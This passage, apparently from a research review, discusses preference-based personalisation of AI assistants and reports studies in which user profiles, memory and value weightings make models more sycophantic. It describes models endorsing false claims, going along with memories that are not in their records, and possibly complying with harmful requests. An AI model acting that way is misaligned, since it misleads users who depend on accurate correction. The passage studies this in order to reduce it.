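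A possible remedy is to aim for what the person would want if they were better informed. This works when preferences change through learning, as when a user asks for longer answers after a short one proves misleading. It doesn't help the writer, because neither taste is better informed than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such cases require a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and that it can't come from the person's preferences alone.

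### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. A preference ranks two options without giving the reasons for the ranking. One user may pick a short answer because they are in a hurry, and another because they dislike jargon. Tomorrow the first may have time for a long answer, while the second still won't want jargon. Preferences also change with time, circumstances and social pressure, so there may be no single set of preferences for an assistant to match. And some wishes, such as a wish to hurt someone, are unacceptable no matter who has them.

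One proposal is that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, rather than aim to satisfy each user's preferences. It would still learn those preferences, but as information about how to help the user.

The best defence of learning from choices draws partly on the same paper, in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions can work in narrow contexts. Their examples include buying groceries, planning a trip and solving maths homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or correctness against verbosity. Many personalisation methods make similar trade-offs when they adjust the length, tone or detail of answers. Mistakes are also easy to correct, because a user who gets too short an answer can ask for more. Standards for a good assistant can't replace information from a user's choices, since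 they don't specify how long that user's answers should be.

Choices can also be evidence of people's standards. When annotators pick the more helpful of two responses, they apply a standard of helpfulness, and the reward model learns an approximation of it. The disagreement is therefore more about how much weight to give choices than whether to learn from them. This is a convincing reason to rely on choices when setting the length of an answer, but a much weaker one when deciding whether the assistant should endorse a false belief or encourage a reckless plan.

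Shared standards also have a drawback, because someone has to decide when they override the user. A writer who knowingly wants only praise after a bad day has a reasonable claim to it, but a strict rule against flattery would forbid it.

### Flattery from choices and profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count a response as sycophantic only if it endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that the model should have corrected or qualified in that context. In Chatbot Arena votes, the more agreeable response was preferred 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, with ties in the rest. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate.

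People don't always prefer flattery. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable responses had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries, they had a disadvantage of 2.3 points, so people slightly preferred to see the claim challenged. The datasets differed in their people, questions and instructions, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

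A personal reward could still be riskier than a pooled one, because it gives each person more of what they chose, while a pooled reward averages the preferences of people who enjoy validation and people who dislike it. The evidence for this is indirect. In *PRISM-X*, both the pooled and the personalised models were more sycophantic than the original, so fitting to individuals may not have been the cause.

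An objective that sounds harmless can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on each value and another to score well on its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was higher for all 20 values than for their opposites, by 3.0 points on average and by 6.0 for supportiveness. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A user who raises the weight on supportiveness may therefore get fewer corrections without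 asking for that.

The clearest evidence concerns information about the user in the prompt. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without a student's history, and had another model judge whether the answers pointed out wrongdoing by the person asking. A memory profile, which condenses the history into a few details, raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Even a synthetic conversation, which came from no user, made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable, so personalisation does not explain all of the effect.

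Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for synthetic people. Placing the matching person's profile directly before a message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The rate rose for every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot.

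Assistants with memory can also flatter in a way that others can't, by going along with a user who refers to a memory that isn't in the assistant's records. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, tests for this.

Personalization could also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Several of the methods described earlier let users choose how much weight to give harmlessness, including none. A system that infers weights from choices could likewise infer a weight of zero for someone who always prefers compliance to refusal. The sycophancy studies don't measure this risk.

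### Objectives outside the user's control

One response is to let users adjust only some of the objectives. In the navigation system of Sethuraman and colleagues, the four adjustable weights don't cover reaching the goal or avoiding collisions. The language model that writes the rules also receives these two requirements, so that it can reject instructions that conflict with them. The researchers didn't test whether a determined user could get around these restrictions.

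Fixing the weight on one objective does not stop a language model from sacrificing it to others. Suppose every user has a weight of 1 on accuracy and chooses their own weight w on agreeableness. A candid answer scores 9 on accuracy and 2 on agreeableness, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. The flattering answer wins whenever w exceeds about 0.71. Requiring a minimum accuracy of 6 would exclude it at any w. With best-of-n sampling, the system could discard every response below the minimum and rank the rest by the user's weights.

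As a simpler safeguard, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the user's profile out of the prompt when a task calls for factual correction. The assistant could still use the profile to choose a format or an example. This safeguard requires the system to recognise such tasks in advance, and it doesn't remove preferences already trained into the model's parameters.

Fixed objectives also need accurate scores. The automated grader in the sycophancy study agreed with the human majority on 92% of 299 responses. In the tests with profiles, its input also included notes on whether each user's claim was valid. An assistant in ordinary use would have to judge validity without such notes.
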